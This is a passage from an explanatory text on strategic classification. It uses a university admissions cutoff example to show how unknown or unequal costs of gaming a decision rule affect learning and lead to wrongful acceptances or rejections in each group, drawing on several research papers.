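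Their result for people with different costs holds only when the differences are small. The decision-maker must know the range of reaches in advance, and the largest and smallest may differ by at most half the margin, which is the distance between the ideal boundary and the nearest person on either side. If nobody in the running example started between 0.4 and 0.6, the margin would be 0.1 and the reaches could differ by at most 0.05, but they differ by 0.125.

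In *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation*, Shao, Blum and Montasser place no limit on how much people differ in how far they can change their features. The decision-maker has a list of candidate rules, one of which would make no mistakes once people had responded to it. How quickly the decision-maker can find that rule depends mainly on when it sees people's starting features. It learns fastest if it sees them before choosing a rule, as when a teacher knows her students' abilities from class before she sets a take-home assignment, even if some students then get help from a language model.

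If the decision-maker sees a person's starting features first, it can rank the candidate rules by how far she would have to move to satisfy each one, and publish the rule in the middle. If she is qualified but fails, she could not move as far as the published rule required. The perfect rule would have accepted her, so it must require a shorter move, and the decision-maker can discard every rule that requires at least as much movement as the published one. If she is unqualified and gets in, it can discard every rule that requires no more than the published one. Each mistake removes about half of the remaining rules, so a list of 1,000 rules leads to about ten mistakes at most.

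If the decision-maker sees each person's starting features only after publishing the rule, and people arrive in the least helpful order, the worst case is 999 mistakes. When people arrive at random, a method from Shao and colleagues still learns fairly quickly from starting features seen afterwards. The fast methods also require that each person can move the same distance in every direction. If some people lack a particular option, such as a relative with a good credit card, learning can be slow even when the decision-maker sees everyone's starting features in advance.

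The guarantee does not cover the running example, because every common cutoff misclassifies somebody and so no list of common cutoffs contains a perfect rule. A list of rules with separate cutoffs for the two groups would contain one, but the university would have to be allowed to use such rules.

### Preparing for a range of costs

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld study decisions that can't be made by trial and error, because the decision-maker can publish a rule only once or because even one bad round would do serious harm. Their worst-case method needs only features and outcomes recorded before anyone responds to the rule, plus a set of plausible costs that the decision-maker must supply. They prove that their algorithms approach the rule with the best worst case and give an upper limit on its error rate, which still holds if costs later change within the set.

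In the running example, suppose the university knows only that the cost lies between 4 and 8 per unit, so the right cutoff could be anywhere from 0.625 to 0.75. The cutoff with the smallest worst-case error is halfway between, at 0.6875, where the error rate is at most 6.25 per cent. (This calculation counts mistakes directly, while the algorithms minimise an approximation that is easier to compute.)

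Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's model considers one cost function at a time for the whole population, so its protection against an uncertain cost does not remove the effects of unequal costs. If one group has a cost of 4 and another has a cost of 8, the limit of 6.25 per cent still holds in this example, but the cutoff is the same as under the minimax method, so the mistakes in each group are just as one-sided.

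### Estimating each group's reach

Bong shows how to estimate reach for each group separately. The decision-maker keeps a known rule fixed and observes how far below the cutoff each initially ineligible person started and whether she got in. If someone succeeds from 0.24 below the cutoff, her group's reach is at least 0.24. If another member of the group fails from 0.26 below, the group's reach is less than 0.26. In simulations where everyone in a group had the same reach and responded exactly, the midpoint between the final lower and upper bounds typically missed the true reach by about 0.003.

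The estimate will usually be less precise for a small group. If starting scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the nearest people on either side of a group's effective cutoff are on average about 0.002 apart in a group of 1,000 and about 0.02 apart in a group of 100. A decision-maker that uses the upper end of each range, to be sure of excluding unqualified people, will therefore tend to overstate a small group's reach by more and turn away more of its qualified members.

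Bong's method avoids the identification problem by using starting scores. But no single reach fits a group whose members value a place differently. The estimate also applies only to the rule people were responding to. In the earlier example of a test and coursework, the ratio of the groups' reaches depended on the weights, so an estimate made under one set of weights could be badly wrong under another.

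*Who's Gaming the System?* (2024) proposes a method that only ranks agents by how much they tend to game. For each pair of agents, the method estimates how the rate of favourable decisions would change if one took the other's place, and it builds the ranking from these comparisons. A researcher who treated each group as an agent could learn which group games more, but not the ratio of their costs. The ranking would also be wrong if the groups differed in relevant ways that the data did not record.

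### What happens when the estimate is wrong

Errors in estimated costs move the cutoff, and the direction of the error determines who is harmed. Suppose the university in the running example can set a separate cutoff for each group. It knows that the lower-cost group's cost is 4 per unit, but it has to guess the ratio between the two groups' costs. The other group's true cost is 8 per unit.

| Assumed ratio | Higher-cost group's cutoff | Its effective cutoff | Mistakes in that group |
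|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 12.5% wrongly rejected |
| 1.5 | 0.667 | 0.542 | 4.2% wrongly rejected |
| 2 (correct) | 0.625 | 0.5 | None |
| 3 | 0.583 | 0.458 | 4.2% wrongly accepted |
| 4 | 0.563 | 0.438 | 6.3% wrongly accepted |

Assuming equal costs is more harmful here than assuming a cost ratio twice as high as the true one. The cutoff never falls below 0.5, however high the assumed ratio, so the university would never wrongly accept more than 12.5 per cent of the group.

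With a common cutoff, the cost the university assumes determines which mistakes it makes in each group. If it assumes that everyone's cost is 4, it publishes a cutoff of 0.75, and its only mistakes are rejecting qualified members of the higher-cost group. If it assumes the average cost of 6, it publishes a cutoff of 0.667, wrongly accepting 8.3 per cent of the lower-cost group and wrongly rejecting 4.2 per cent of the higher-cost group.

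The identification problem can lead a university to wrongly accept or wrongly reject applicants. Suppose both groups have a cost of 4 per unit, but one has half the other's density in the range around and below the cutoff. Its spike is half as large, so a university that assumes equal densities will conclude that its costs are twice as high. The university lowers that group's cutoff to 0.625 and wrongly accepts everyone who starts between 0.375 and 0.5. Missing a real cost difference can be worse. If the higher-cost group has twice the other's density, the two spikes are the same size and the costs look equal. The university then publishes a cutoff of 0.75 for both groups and wrongly rejects a quarter of the higher-cost group.

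An error of a given size also matters more when costs are low, because reach is the inverse of cost. Underestimating a cost by 1 raises the estimated reach by 0.083 if the true cost is 4, but by only 0.018 if it is 8. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld find the same effect across features, where a tiny error in the cost of the easiest feature to change can do great harm.

They also calculate how misjudging people's reach affects accuracy when features follow bell-shaped distributions. Suppose a single score averages 1 for qualified people and −1 for unqualified people, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for both. A decision-maker who knows people's reach is right 97.7 per cent of the time. Accuracy falls to 92 per cent if the decision-maker misjudges reach by 0.5, and to 75 per cent if the error is 1. If the estimate is right for one group but another group's reach is 0.5 shorter, nearly all the extra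 mistakes are rejections of qualified people in the second group. The decision-maker rejects 16 per cent of them, compared with 2.3 per cent of qualified people in the first group.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld explain that assuming low costs and setting a strict cutoff as a precaution can fail. Some of the people who change their features in response are qualified applicants correcting a wrong rejection, and a strict cutoff can prevent that correction.

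A rough estimate of costs can still be much better than none. In one simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, some people's gaming ability was ten times that of others. Once people responded, a standard rule that ignored manipulation had an average squared error of about 3,960, compared with 1.9 for a rule based on the true costs. A rule that used doubled costs and ignored the links between features had an error of 10.8. The researchers chose the simulation to show how standard methods can fail, so the difference will often be smaller.

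Estimates may also go out of date. Alhanouti and colleagues cite evidence that lax oversight and the design of online platforms can lower the cost of manipulation and so increase gaming.
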